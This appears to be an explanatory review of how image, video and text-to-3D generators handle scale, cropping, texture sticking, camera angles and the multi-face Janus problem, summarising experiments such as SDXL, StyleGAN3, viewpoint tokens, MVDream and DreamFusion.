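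FLUX.1 groups its latent cells into tokens of 16 by 16 pixels, and more than half of the objects in the training set were smaller than one token. Generating at twice the resolution and shrinking the result took five times as long and reduced the shortfall in detected objects only from 36 to 32 per cent, which suggests that token size is not the whole problem.

Changing the training helped more. A diffusion model learns by reducing its average error over the whole grid, and the boxes covered only about 1.5 per cent of it. Jeong and colleagues made errors inside the boxes count three times as much, which raised their share of the total to about 4.4 per cent and cut the shortfall to 19 per cent. Making the model attend more strongly to the layout while generating reduced the shortfall to 15 per cent. The autoencoder and the resolution did not change, so compression can't have caused most of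 the omissions. The images were views from straight above, made with an adapter trained for the purpose, so the proportions may differ for people at the end of a street.

*SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) provides another sign that the autoencoder isn't solely to blame. The paper added an optional second diffusion model for the last, least noisy steps of generation. This second model works in the same latent space and uses the same decoder, but it improved faces and detailed backgrounds. In a comparison that also included two older models, people chose the refined pictures 48 per cent of the time and the unrefined ones 37 per cent.

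Small faces are still a serious problem for generators that build a picture from discrete tokens, much as a language model builds a sentence from words. A typical system divides the picture into 16-pixel cells and replaces each cell with one of 16,384 entries in a codebook. Each token carries 14 bits, so a 32-pixel face gets four tokens, or 56 bits. In *InsightTok*, Yue, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual training gives small faces and text too little weight, and they add penalties based on face and text recognition. With these penalties, their system scored 0.16 on TokBench's small faces in 512-pixel pictures, compared with 0.08 to 0.12 for other systems with a codebook of that size. FLUX.1's autoencoder, which stores continuous numbers, scores 0.71 on the same test.

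### Cut-off heads and crop coordinates

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 sometimes drew a cat with the top of its head missing. Podell and colleagues attribute this to the way the training program prepared photographs. It needed pictures of one size, so it shrank each photograph until the shorter side fitted and then cut a square from a random place along the longer side. If a portrait photograph becomes 512 pixels wide and 768 tall, the square can start anywhere from 0 to 256 pixels below the top. A square that starts at 200 may cut off a standing person's head, even though the caption still describes a whole person.

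A generator trained this way learns a mixture of all the crops c:

p(x | y) = Σ p(c) × p(x | y, c)

The headless pictures are correct samples from this distribution, for the same reason that shifted faces appeared in the output of some GANs trained on altered photographs. To fix this, SDXL gave the network c during training, as two numbers that record how many pixels the program had cut from the top and left. The network can then learn p(x | y, c) for each crop separately. A user who sets both numbers to zero when generating a picture usually gets a centred, complete subject, while other values produce off-centre framings. The evidence for this is a set of example pictures, not a measurement of how often heads are cut off.

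Enlarging small photographs makes them blurry, and an image generator may learn the blur. But discarding every photograph with a side shorter than 256 pixels would have removed 39 per cent of SDXL's training data. Podell and colleagues kept the small photographs and gave the network each photograph's original height and width. They compared three models on ImageNet at 512 pixels, using FID, where lower is better. The model trained only on photographs that needed no enlarging scored 43.8, the one trained on all photographs scored 39.8, and the one also given their sizes scored 36.5.

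In both cases, a number that had affected the training pictures but had not been given to the network became an input that the user can set. The same could be done with camera distance, but the distance is much harder to obtain. The training program does the cropping, so it can log each crop, whereas a web photograph rarely includes a record of how far away the photographer stood.

### Fur that stays on the screen

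Fine detail can also go wrong when an object moves. Gradually changing the latent of StyleGAN2, a GAN from Nvidia known for realistic faces, produces a video in which a head turns or drifts sideways, but much of the hair and skin texture stays at the same pixels, as if the head were moving behind a patterned window. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021), in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, call this texture sticking. In one test, they generated many pictures of an animal from nearby latents and averaged them. Because the animal's position varies slightly, its fur should blur in the average, but with StyleGAN2 much of it stayed sharp.

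When a head generated by StyleGAN2 moves, its hairs can appear stuck to the screen. "Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks" traces this mainly to aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a grid is too coarse for the detail it has to represent. StyleGAN2 starts from a 4 by 4 grid and repeatedly doubles its resolution. Simple methods of doubling leave a faint trace of the old grid. For example, if a layer copies each value into a block of four, later layers can distinguish odd pixels from even ones. The non-linear functions between layers also add edges too sharp for the grid, which creates more false patterns. All these traces indicate where a pixel is on the screen. During training, the network learns to amplify them and to place hairs by screen position instead of by the position of the head.

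StyleGAN3, a redesign of StyleGAN2, removes these clues. It uses much better filters when doubling the resolution. It applies each non-linear function on a finer grid, then filters out any detail the normal grid can't represent. It also computes a margin beyond the picture's edges, since the edges reveal position, and drops the random noise that StyleGAN2 adds at each pixel.

To measure the result, the researchers shifted the network's input and generated a picture, then generated a picture from the unshifted input and shifted that. The two should match:

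EQ-T = 10 × log₁₀(range² / average squared difference)

On faces at 1,024 pixels, StyleGAN2 scored 15.9 decibels and the basic version of StyleGAN3 scored 61.7. The typical difference between the two pictures fell from about 16 per cent of the brightness range to less than 0.1 per cent. The FID barely changed, so testing only still pictures would not have revealed the improvement. A second version, which also handles rotation in the picture plane, took about twice as long to train as StyleGAN2.

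Game engines also filter out detail too fine for the pixel grid when they draw a distant brick wall from a mipmap. This filtering only prevents shimmer. The bricks stay in place on the wall because the artist has tied each point of the texture to a point on the mesh. StyleGAN3 has no mesh, but after the redesign some of its internal layers developed patterns that resemble a coordinate system, which the network seems to use to attach detail to surfaces.

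The attachment is imperfect. Teeth still fail to move correctly when a head turns, and Karras and colleagues suspect that the discriminator, which they did not redesign, gives higher scores to images with front teeth at certain pixels. *Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads* (2022) found bands in the skin texture of nearly every sample that Karras and colleagues had selected for display, and one face without eyelashes. The redesign also covers only shifts and rotations within the image plane. Changes of scale were left to future work, so detail in StyleGAN3's images is not guaranteed to behave properly when an object approaches.

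### Moving the camera or changing the lens

In a dolly zoom, film-makers move the camera back while zooming in, so that the actor stays the same size and the background seems to grow.

In the earlier example, the 1.8-metre person at 12 metres was 150 pixels tall and the 10-metre tree at 50 metres was 200. If the camera moves back 12 metres and the focal length doubles to 2,000 pixels, the person is 2,000 × 1.8 / 24 = 150 pixels tall, as before. The tree is now 62 metres away and 2,000 × 10 / 62, or about 323, pixels tall. Dividing one height by the other cancels the focal length:

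tree height / person height = (10 / Z_tree) / (1.8 / Z_person)

This ratio changes only when the camera moves, so it shows whether a generator has imitated a walk or a zoom. A prompt term such as "close-up" doesn't specify which.

*Generative Photography* (2025) gives a generator the focal length as a number between 24 and 70 millimetres. It adapts a video model so that the frames show one scene at different lens settings instead of at different times, which helps the model learn to change the setting without changing the scene. To make training examples, the researchers cropped wide-angle pictures to match each lens's field of view. Going from 24 to 70 millimetres enlarges everything about 2.9 times and keeps the middle 12 per cent of the picture's area. Like the zoom directions in GANs, which also came from crops, this training gives control over the lens but not over distance.

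Current generators also get the relative sizes of objects wrong. At equal distances, a mug and a horse should appear in the ratio of their true heights. *GenScale* (2026) tested such pairs and found that generators systematically drew small objects too large and large ones too small. One reason may be that photographers move closer to a mug and further from a horse so that each fills the frame, which makes the two look more alike in size in photographs than they are. A game engine avoids this error as long as the artist has modelled both objects to scale.

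### Making zoom levels agree

A user who wants a better view of a distant person can ask an image editor to enlarge and sharpen that part of the picture. *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (2026) tested one of Google's editors on damaged and low-quality images, including small faces and crowds. The results were sharp, with recognisable faces, but the editor added textures missing from the originals and sometimes altered colours and backgrounds. Editors can now usually make a small face look convincing, but it is often impossible to recover the right face from a few pixels, because many different faces would look the same at that size.

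A close-up of a generated scene should agree with the wide shot, even though there is no true detail to recover. *Generative Powers of Ten* (2023) achieves this by generating all the zoom levels together. The user writes a prompt for each level, such as a forest, then a tree, then a beetle on its bark. The system keeps a stack of pictures, each showing the middle of the previous one at a higher magnification. The centre of each wider picture is a shrunken copy of the closer ones.

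At each denoising step, an ordinary text-to-image model predicts a clean picture for every level separately, and the predictions are inconsistent. The same bark might run diagonally in the beetle's picture and vertically in the tree's. The system splits the predictions into coarse and fine detail and averages them wherever two levels cover the same area at the same coarseness. The finest detail comes only from the closest level. The system then rebuilds every picture from the merged stack, adds matching noise to all of them and takes the next step. Because this happens from the first step, the levels develop a common layout while they are still mostly noise. If each level doubles the magnification, moving ten levels down the stack magnifies the scene about a thousand times.

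The stack resembles a set of mipmaps, except that an engine computes the smaller copies from one finished texture, while here the large and small versions influence each other as they form. The stack also gives the generator a simple kind of shared state, which it lacks when a wide shot and a close-up are requested separately. All the pictures still show the scene from a single camera position, so zooming in on the beetle produces no parallax.

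## Asking for a chosen camera angle, and training on rendered views

Users of image generators usually have to describe a camera angle in words, such as 30 degrees to the left of a car's front. In *Camera Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Learning Viewpoint Tokens*, Lu, Fowlkes and Berg asked GPT-5's image generation for a white sedan at 30 or 45 degrees to the left or right of the front view. In the three results they show, the cars all face in nearly the same direction. They also asked Google's Nano Banana for an SUV from behind and to the left, using three wordings, one of which gave the azimuth as about 220 degrees. The model still often drew the wrong view.

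The ambiguity of "left" can't explain why the three cars have the same orientation, because a generator that only swapped left and right would have drawn mirror images of the sedan. *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (2026) does describe models that put things on the wrong side of a person or object because they treat its own left as the viewer's left.

These are a few selected pictures, and both systems have successors. Larger tests of newer models show related problems, especially in image editors, which change an existing picture on request.

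### Editors that turn the head

For *An Evaluation Framework for Generating Multi-View Images of a Person in a Scene*, Majid, Kim and Sapiro used 40 generated pictures of people facing the camera in ordinary rooms. They prompted GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2, Nano Banana Pro and Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 to move the camera to the person's left or right, and collected 240 edits from each model. Moving a real camera to someone's side would show a different part of the room behind them. The models tended to leave the room as it was and turn the person's head. They also tended to turn it towards the side named in the prompt, although moving the camera to that side should make the face point the other way.

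Majid and colleagues propose a way to tell the two cases apart. One network estimates the angle of the head before and after the edit. Another estimates how far the camera has turned, using only the background, with the person blacked out. If the camera circles a motionless person by 60 degrees, both estimates should change by 60. If the head turns and the camera doesn't move, only the first changes.

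Their comparison of the editors uses a simpler measure, how much the background pixels changed, which doesn't show whether the new background is correct. They also tested the Qwen editor with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that somebody had trained for camera moves. By mean squared error, the editor with the adapter changed the background more than four times as much as the average for the two Nano Banana models and the ordinary Qwen editor. About 12 per cent of its edits were still similar to the ordinary editors' output on this measure.

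Majid and colleagues suspect that these networks tend to copy the background in place because of how they mark positions. Each patch of a picture carries its coordinates, and the attention layers tend to link patches with the same coordinates. The test fits this explanation but doesn't rule out others. If the explanation is right, the adapter's results suggest that training can largely overcome the tendency.

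### Measuring the distance from the requested view

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialEdit*, measured how far editors end up from the requested camera. Their instructions ask for turns around an object in steps of 45 degrees, tilts in steps of 15 degrees, and moves closer or farther away. A network called VGGT estimates the camera's position and direction from the original picture, the correct picture and the edited one. The score combines two errors:

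viewpoint error = ½ × (distance from the correct position / distance the camera should have moved + angle from the correct direction / 90°)

An editor that returned the original picture unchanged would cover none of the distance, so the first term would be 1. The second term would be 0.5 for a 45-degree turn, making the total 0.75. The total would be 1 for a 90-degree turn and about 0.58 for a 15-degree tilt.

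Nano Banana had an average error of 0.845, ByteDance's Seedream 4 had 0.839, and LongCat-Image-Edit, the best existing editor in the main comparison, had 0.802. These averages are no better than an unchanged picture would get on the 45-degree turns, although the test mixes several kinds of camera move, so there is no single unchanged-picture score for the whole test. Three commercial video generators did worse, with errors between 1.02 and 1.35 in the last frame.

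Pictures with the wrong camera angle can look fine, and AI judges often miss the error. Xiao and colleagues rendered views of a scene at finely spaced positions and used each measure to rank them by distance from a target. The ranking by viewpoint error had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true order, compared with 0.45 for GPT-4.1's visual judgments.

*MindView* (2026) gave image generators six photographs of a real room and an instruction, such as to move forward and then turn, and compared each result with a real photograph taken from the target position. GPT-Image-2 had the highest overall score of the eleven generators, 57.9 out of 100. It scored 84.6 for picture quality but only 49.9 for the camera's direction and 39.1 for its position. The direction score falls evenly from 100 for a perfect match to 0 at an error of 60 degrees, so a score of 49.9 means the average error was at least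 30 degrees. By the same reasoning, the camera was at least 1.2 metres from the right place on average.

Providing ten photographs of the room instead of six lowered the overall score of all eleven generators, even though the share of the target view that appeared in at least one photograph rose from 88 to 92 per cent. So a lack of information about the room doesn't account for most of the errors.

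A newer model, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, solved 64 per cent of 200 spatial editing tasks in *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The tasks also cover things like distance, size and which objects are next to each other, so this figure can't show how well the model handles camera angles.

### Five numbers as one extra word

A text-to-image model turns each word or part of a word in a prompt into a token, represented by a list of numbers. Lu and colleagues added a token for the camera. They placed every object at the origin, facing the same way, so that "left" and "front" always meant the same thing. They described the camera with five parameters: the azimuth, the elevation, the distance measured in object sizes, and two small turns (pitch and yaw) that move the object away from the centre of the frame.

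The azimuth needs special treatment because 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same view, although the numbers are far apart. Its sine and cosine don't have this problem. The input to the encoder is therefore six numbers:

φ = [sin(azimuth), cos(azimuth), elevation, distance, pitch, yaw]

A small three-layer network converts them into a token of the same length as the word tokens, and the program inserts that token next to the description of the object. The researchers trained this network together with the image generator so the generator could learn to use the new token. Their main version used the Harmon generator and took about 28 hours to train on a single A100 chip.

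Web photographs rarely come with these five numbers, but a renderer needs them to make a picture. Lu and colleagues rendered 3,111 three-dimensional models of animals, vehicles, people and furniture from 120 random viewpoints each, producing about 373,000 labelled pictures on transparent backgrounds.

A generator that trains only on such pictures can lose its ability to draw complex scenes and follow detailed prompts. The researchers therefore rendered 800 of the objects from 20 viewpoints each, and had Nano Banana turn the renders into photorealistic scenes with new colours and backgrounds. They removed pictures with a changed pose, a mismatched background or a floating object, which left about 6,600. Nano Banana often fails to produce an angle described in words, but it preserved the angle of a render often enough to be useful.

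The training samples were split evenly between plain renders and photorealistic pictures. Training ran for 7,500 steps of 192 pictures each, so the generator trained on each plain render about twice and on each photorealistic picture about 110 times.

### How close the pictures came

The researchers compared their method with three others. Compass Control (2025) also adds a token to the prompt, but the token specifies only the azimuth, and a box shows where the object should go. Stable Virtual Camera (2025) receives a picture and generates the view from another camera position. ControlNet steers a text-to-image model with a depth map. In this test the map came from a 3D object already in the correct pose, so ControlNet had information a user would not normally have.

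The test covered 37 objects, with 5,550 pictures at random viewpoints. A separate network estimated the camera angle in each.

| Method | Mean azimuth error | Median azimuth error |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint tokens | 18.1° | 7.6° |
| Compass Control | 31.1° | 11.6° |
| Stable Virtual Camera | 54.9° | 23.5° |
| ControlNet with true depth | 25.7° | 5.3° |

The means are much higher than the medians because some pictures are far off. With viewpoint tokens, half of the errors are below 7.6 degrees, so the other half must average more than 28 degrees to give a mean of 18.1. ControlNet has the lowest median but a higher mean than viewpoint tokens. One likely reason is that a depth map records shape but not which end is the front. The back of a car can look much like its front in a depth map, and a car drawn the wrong way round has an error of 180 degrees. *DiTailed* (2026) found two clusters of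 azimuth errors in nearly all the models it tested, and these models often got the requested view entirely wrong.

The comparison isn't quite even. Stable Virtual Camera started from a front view made by another model and had to generate the hidden sides of that particular object. The estimating network also makes errors, averaging 4 degrees on one type of picture with known angles and 11 degrees on the photorealistic training pictures. It trained partly on the same two sets as the viewpoint tokens, which may have made it more accurate on their output.

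The gap between the two token methods comes mostly from less familiar objects. Compass Control had a mean error of 18.6 degrees on eleven objects from its own test, close to the 16.2 degrees for the viewpoint tokens. On 26 more varied objects, its error doubled to 37.3 degrees, while the error for the viewpoint tokens rose only to 19.1. Compass Control often replaced new objects with ones from its training set. For example, when asked for Santa Claus, it once drew a shoe that looked like him.

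Lu and colleagues also ran a harder test, using views from behind and views from 40 degrees above. The mean azimuth error rose from 18.1 to 23.3 degrees for the viewpoint tokens, from 31.1 to 39.1 for Compass Control, and from 25.7 to 33.7 for ControlNet. They combine the results for the two kinds of view, so we can't tell how much of the increase comes from back views. The renders covered all azimuths evenly, so a shortage of back views among them can't be the cause. The generator's earlier training on web pictures, where front views are more common, may still have an effect. The estimating network may also be less accurate on these views.

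The training made the models more accurate at producing a requested angle but more likely to give objects the wrong colour. GenEval, a standard test of text-to-image models, checks among other things whether objects have the requested colours. Harmon's colour score fell from 92.6 to 76.6 after the training, and its score for drawing a single requested object fell from 99.9 to 94.4. Compass Control's colour score was 58.8, against 85 for the version of Stable Diffusion it was built on.

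### What the renders left out

The 120 views of each object leave out many possible views. The renders used one lens, with a field of view of about 54 degrees. The camera never rolled to one side, and its pitch and yaw stayed within 15 degrees of the direction to the object. Its elevation ranged from 0 to 45 degrees, so the set has no views from below or directly above.

The distance varied only from 1.33 to 2 times the object's size. With this lens, an object 2 metres wide fills about 49 per cent of the picture's width from 4 metres away and about 73 per cent from 2.7 metres. The token can therefore control a car that fills much of the frame, but its training included no examples of a car at the end of a street. ImageNet's photographs have a similar gap, since their objects fill about half the picture on average.

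An experimenter could easily render the missing views, but making them photorealistic is harder. When Lu and colleagues gave Nano Banana renders from 75 degrees above, or with the camera rolled by 30 degrees, it often failed to preserve the view, so they left such views out of the dataset. One generator's difficulty with unusual views can therefore limit the training data of the next generator.

### Starting from one picture

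Viewpoint tokens control the angle of an object that the generator invents. Novel view synthesis starts from a picture of an existing object and produces another view of it. Zero-1-to-3, which Ruoshi Liu and colleagues published in 2023, was an influential early example based on a diffusion model. They retrained Stable Diffusion on renders from Objaverse, a large public collection of 3D models. For each training example, the network received one render of an object and the change in camera position as numbers, and had to produce another render of the same object. It learned to sample from

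p(new view | given view, camera change)

The renders supply scarce views, and the network receives the camera viewpoint and a picture of the particular object as inputs. But the only record of that object is the picture, which shows just one side.

Suppose someone provides a photograph of the front of a backpack and asks for two views from behind, one from the left and one from the right. If the system generates the views in separate runs, the second doesn't depend on the details it made up for the first. It might draw a red pocket on the back in one view and no pocket in the other, even though each view fits the photograph and the requested camera angle.

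Some successors, such as SyncDreamer and Zero123++ (both from 2023), reduce this problem by generating several views in one process, so how the object's back looks in one view can influence the others. Stable Virtual Camera extends the approach from single objects to whole scenes and can use several input pictures. With more pictures, the model has less to invent, but it still has to invent any surface that none of them shows.

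Developers have also trained video generators on computer graphics. In *Synthetic Video Enhances Physical Fidelity in Video Synthesis* (2025), Qi Zhao and colleagues added videos rendered with Unreal Engine, a game engine, and Blender, a 3D graphics program, to a generator's training data. Rendered objects keep their shape as the camera moves, and the researchers report that the added videos made the generator's output more physically consistent. They also say that the generator still lacks a deep understanding of physics. It learns from the frames without the meshes or coordinates used to render them, so the training does not give it a stored scene.

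### Words or numbers

All these training sets add both unusual views and information about the camera. Some experiments vary one while holding the other at least partly fixed.

*CameraEditor* (2026) compared three ways of specifying the camera for an image editor. The researchers trained three versions of the editor from the same video generator, with the same data. The first version received the requested camera as a text prompt, the second as numbers describing the line of sight through each pixel, and the third as a pair of pictures showing the same camera change in a different scene. The researchers then measured how far above or below the horizon each part of the edited picture appeared to point, and compared this with the correct picture. The mean squared error was 0.209 with the text prompt, 0.175 with the numbers and 0.092 with the example pictures.

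A better camera input therefore helped without any new views. But the test included only tilts, rolls and lens changes, which the researchers made by cropping panoramas. Like turning a camera on the spot, these changes produce no parallax and don't reveal the back of an object, so the result may not carry over to a camera that moves around a car.

The way a system encodes the camera numbers also affects accuracy. When Lu and colleagues replaced their six-number input with a more elaborate encoding of the same camera, based on waves of many frequencies, the mean azimuth error rose from 18 to 61 degrees. When they trained the camera token but left the generator unchanged, the error was 40 degrees. A camera input is of limited use if the generator hasn't learned to use it. In *CamCanvas* (2026), the video model LingBot-World turned the camera by only 1.7 degrees when given a command to turn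 it by 40.

Other experiments still gave instructions in words but changed the training pictures. Xiao and colleagues trained their own editor on half a million examples made with Blender, and its viewpoint error fell from 0.890 to 0.243. *MindView* trained an open model called BAGEL on 20,000 examples from real rooms, and its overall score rose from 40.0 to 64.4, above GPT-Image-2's 57.9. BAGEL's picture quality was still much lower than GPT-Image-2's, at 61.8 against 84.6. The training and test rooms were different but came from the same three collections.

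A generator can learn to follow angles described in words, and the training pictures don't have to be rendered. BAGEL learned from frames of real recordings whose camera positions were known. With both the Blender renders and the recordings, each instruction came with a picture of the correct result. Web captions rarely state an angle, so they teach a generator little about what "45 degrees to the left" should look like.

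Words may work best for the angles that appear in training, as they did for circle sizes in the earlier experiment. SpatialEdit, the editor that Xiao and colleagues trained, may have this weakness. Its object rotations use eight named views, such as "front-right". In *Seeing vs. Knowing*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested it on those eight views, and an AI judge marked 89 per cent of its results as correct. On another test with arbitrary angles, the figure was 19 per cent. Other editors also did worse on the second test (Qwen-Image-Edit fell from 70 to 6 per cent), so the eight training views can't account for the whole drop.

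It is uncertain how much view coverage matters by itself. When Lu and colleagues trained without the plain renders, they used only the 6,600 photorealistic pictures, less than 2 per cent of the total. The mean azimuth error rose only from 18.1 to 23.0 degrees, but the errors in pitch and yaw more than tripled. For azimuth, having a large number of views therefore seems to matter less than having some labelled examples from all sides. The most direct test of coverage in a generator of realistic pictures would be to add rare views without also adding information about the angle, and none of these experiments did that.

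### Eight views of one object

Most of these tests score each picture separately, so they would miss a car whose wheels change from one view to the next. Zhang and Zhang tested agreement between views directly. They had several editors turn the object in each of 61 photographs to eight directions, 45 degrees apart. In their own method, a program builds a 3D model of the object from the photograph, guessing its hidden sides. It turns and renders the model, then gives the render and the photograph to an image editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, which produces the final picture. All eight pictures are therefore based on the same 3D model.

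Twenty-one volunteers saw two sets of eight views at a time and chose the set that looked more like photographs of one real object. They preferred the method with the shared 3D model to the ordinary FLUX.1 Kontext in 59 of 63 comparisons. They also preferred it to Qwen-Image-Edit and SpatialEdit, the two strongest editors without a 3D model, in 43 of 63. An AI judge favoured it over SpatialEdit only slightly, at 57 per cent. The editors also differ in their training, so the shared 3D model may not explain the whole preference.

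Consistency alone is also a poor measure. Zhang and Zhang first tried a different AI judge, which gave eight copies of the unedited photograph high scores for consistency. They therefore told the volunteers and the final judge to rate a set as worse if it barely turned the object. A test of background consistency would similarly have favored the editors that turned the person's head and left the room unchanged.

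Pictures made from a shared 3D model don't always follow it. In another test, Zhang and Zhang inverted the model's colours on surfaces that the photograph didn't show, then measured how much of that change reached the final picture. With ordinary training, 42 per cent of it did. They then trained the editor on examples in which the photograph and the 3D model disagreed, so that it would learn to use the photograph for visible surfaces and the model for hidden ones. This raised the figure to 58 per cent. A game engine would pass on the whole change, apart from the effects of lighting, because it computes the colour of each surface from the stored model. The editor generates the final picture itself, and sometimes replaces the stored back of an object with its own version.

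## Text-to-3D objects that grow several faces

A text-to-3D system turns a written description into a three-dimensional object, which a renderer can then draw from any side. Every view comes from the same stored shape, so two views can't contradict each other the way separately generated pictures can, but the shape itself can still be wrong. Early systems often produced errors such as a dog with a second face on the back of its head. Researchers call this the Janus problem, after the Roman god with two faces. The extra face is part of the stored shape, so it stays in place when the camera moves, and a game engine would render it faithfully.

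### Shaping an object with an image generator

Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022) wanted to generate 3D objects from text without 3D training data, which was scarce. In *DreamFusion*, they used Imagen, a Google text-to-image diffusion model, to correct pictures of an object as it took shape. Imagen's own weights never changed.

DreamFusion stores the object as a neural radiance field, or NeRF. This is a small network that takes a position in space and returns a colour and a density, which measures how opaque the object is at that point. To compute a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera and combines the colours along it, giving more weight to dense points that nothing blocks. A new NeRF starts with random weights. The program then repeats four steps 15,000 times, which takes about an hour and a half:

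1. It picks a random camera and a random light. The camera can have any azimuth, and any elevation from 10 degrees below the object to directly above it.
2. It renders the object from that camera at 64 by 64 pixels.
3. It adds random noise to the render, and Imagen predicts this noise from the noisy picture and the prompt.
4. It compares the prediction with the noise it added and adjusts the NeRF.

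The adjustment uses a method called score distillation sampling. Its gradient is

∇L(θ) = average over t and ε of [ w(t) × (ε̂(z, y, t) − ε) × ∂x/∂θ ]

- θ stands for the weights of the NeRF, and x for the picture rendered from it.
- ε is the noise the program adds, t the noise level, and z the noisy picture.
- y is the prompt, and ε̂ is Imagen's prediction of the noise.
- w(t) sets how much each noise level counts.
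- ∂x/∂θ describes how each pixel would change if each weight of the NeRF changed slightly.

The program moves θ a small distance against this gradient. The exact derivative of Imagen's training error also includes a factor for how Imagen's prediction changes with its input. Poole and colleagues left this factor out because it was slow to compute and unreliable at low noise levels. When they kept it, the pictures were not realistic.

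The formula is easier to interpret in terms of pictures. As in any diffusion model, the noisy picture is √a × x + √(1 − a) × ε, and removing the predicted noise gives an estimate x̂ of the clean picture. Some rearranging then gives

ε̂ − ε = √(a / (1 − a)) × (x − x̂)

So each adjustment moves the render x towards x̂. Zhang and colleagues call x̂ a pseudo-target. The program treats it as the right picture for that camera, although it is only the diffusion model's guess.

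### How the back turns into another front

Imagen doesn't receive the camera parameters. If the camera is behind a half-formed dog, Imagen has only the noisy render and the prompt to go on. Its estimate of the clean picture is roughly an average of all the pictures that could be under the noise, weighted by how probable they are. We can write the odds of a front view against a back view as

odds given the render = odds in the training pictures × how much better the render fits a front than a back

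Suppose the training set has four front views of dogs for every back view. Early on, the render from behind the dog is a blur under heavy noise and fits either view equally well, so the odds of a front view stay at 4 to 1. The estimate is mostly a front view, and the adjustment adds a trace of eyes and snout to the back of the dog. The next time a camera is behind the dog, the render fits a front view slightly better, say by 1.5 to 1, and the odds rise to 6 to 1. As this repeats, a faint face can grow into a complete one.

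Sampling cameras evenly doesn't prevent the extra faces, which appear even though DreamFusion already covers all azimuths. The back gets as many adjustments as the front, but those adjustments still make it look more like a front view. According to *RecDreamer* (2025), a later method called DreamControl instead adapts the choice of cameras to the model's bias.

Score distillation can also turn a moderate preference into a near certainty. An ordinary image generator with 4-to-1 odds against drawing a back would still draw one in a fifth of its pictures. But Poole and colleagues describe score distillation as mode-seeking, meaning it tends to settle on the most probable kind of picture instead of sampling the whole range. They also set the prompt's influence far higher than is usual for image generation. Different random starts gave them very similar objects.

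DreamFusion adds "front view", "side view", "back view" or "overhead view" to Imagen's prompt to match the camera's position. In a test without these words, the generated 3D model of a bulldog in a pirate hat had several faces. Adding the words improved the shape, but they don't fully solve the problem. *Re-imagine the Negative Prompt Algorithm* (2023) suggests that diffusion models only partly follow a view named in the prompt. *Debiasing Diffusion Priors via 3D Attention for Consistent Gaussian Splatting* (2025) finds that a model's bias toward a particular view can override explicit view words.

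The bulldog test also showed a weakness in the measure Poole and colleagues used, which was how often CLIP could pick the right caption for a render. On plain coloured renders, the version that produced the many-faced bulldog scored highest. This measure can miss extra faces because a dog with several faces still looks like a dog from any one side.

Even a perfectly balanced training set might not be enough to prevent extra faces, because a model that evaluates each render separately, without knowing where the camera is, accepts a front view from every side. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023) also note in *MVDream* that some things nearly disappear from certain angles. An axe blade is hardly visible edge-on, so the image model may add another in that view.

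### Counting the views in the predictions

Zhang and colleagues looked for the front bias during the optimisation of an object by saving the estimates x̂ throughout and sorting them into front, side and back views with a CLIP classifier. Front views were overrepresented, even though the program had drawn the cameras evenly. *Structural Energy-Guided Sampling for View-Consistent Text-to-3D* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the work, had already reported this result. The 2026 version added the preliminary LAION-2B count, in which front views also dominated.

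The two counts are consistent with the bias passing from the photographs to the diffusion model and then to the 3D object. However, both depend on CLIP and would exaggerate the share of front views if CLIP recognises them more easily than back views. An earlier paper from the group, *Improving Viewpoint Consistency in 3D Generation via Structure Feature and CLIP Guidance* (2024), notes that CLIP was not designed to recognise viewpoints and gives only coarse guidance about them. The paper proposes retraining CLIP on noisy renders so that it works equally well for common and rare views.

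Counting estimates over the whole process also mixes the bias that causes the extra face with the effects of the face itself, because once an object has a second face, a correct estimate from behind shows a face too. Counting only the earliest estimates, before the object has a clear shape, would separate the two better.

### Steering the predictions towards a back view

Zhang and colleagues also tried to correct the bias without retraining the diffusion model. Their method, structural energy guidance, first uses the model to generate 20 pictures from a prompt such as "corgi, back view". CLIP selects the three that best fit "back view". The program then takes the diffusion model's internal features, which record roughly where the object's parts are, and reduces them to their 64 main directions of variation.

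While the 3D object takes shape, the program computes the same features for the current noisy render. The energy E is the average squared difference between these features and those of the three selected pictures. The program adds its gradient to the predicted noise:

corrected prediction = ε̂ + λ × ∇E

Diffusion models subtract the predicted noise, so adding this term moves the estimate towards the layout of a back view. The strength λ is high while the renders are poor and falls as they improve. For a running corgi, the guidance had a visible effect from about 11.5, and the picture collapsed at 800. An optional check uses CLIP to discard estimates that don't match the requested view.

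The researchers tested the method on 124 prompts with three text-to-3D systems, all based on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They inspected the results by eye and counted an object as a failure if any view other than the front showed misplaced or duplicate facial features.

| System | Janus rate | Janus rate with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| DreamFusion | 72.7% | 63.6% |
| Magic3D | 68.2% | 56.4% |
| LucidDreamer | 58.1% | 48.4% |

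The average reduction is about 10 percentage points, so the guidance prevented roughly one failure in six or seven. The guidance mainly targets views from behind, and traces of eyes, ears or snouts still appeared in views between the front and the side. In a small test with one prompt and five random starts, switching from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.1 reduced DreamFusion's failures from five to three. Adding guidance reduced them further, to two and one.

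All the guidance pictures come from the diffusion model itself, so the model can produce at least some usable back views, and its training data must include some. The more likely problem is a bias toward front views when the noisy render leaves the viewpoint unclear.

### Generating four views together

MVDream changes the diffusion model instead. Shi and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and trained it to generate four pictures of an object at once, from cameras 90 degrees apart. They added a small network that takes in each camera's position, and they extended the attention layers, which normally link patches within one picture, to link patches across all four. If one picture shows the dog's face, the model can use that information when generating the others.

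The training data included renders of about 350,000 objects from Objaverse, each from 32 evenly spaced azimuths. In 30 per cent of the training steps, the model trained on ordinary LAION pictures with the links between views switched off, which helped it keep its general ability to generate images. The model then replaced an ordinary image generator in score distillation.

One of their comparisons helps to separate the possible causes. They trained versions that generated one, two or four views at a time, all with camera parameters as input and otherwise the same settings. The one-view version still had a severe Janus problem, so renders from all sides and a camera input were not enough by themselves. With two views the extra faces became much less common, and with four they almost disappeared. The evidence consists of example objects, without a failure rate, but the differences are large.

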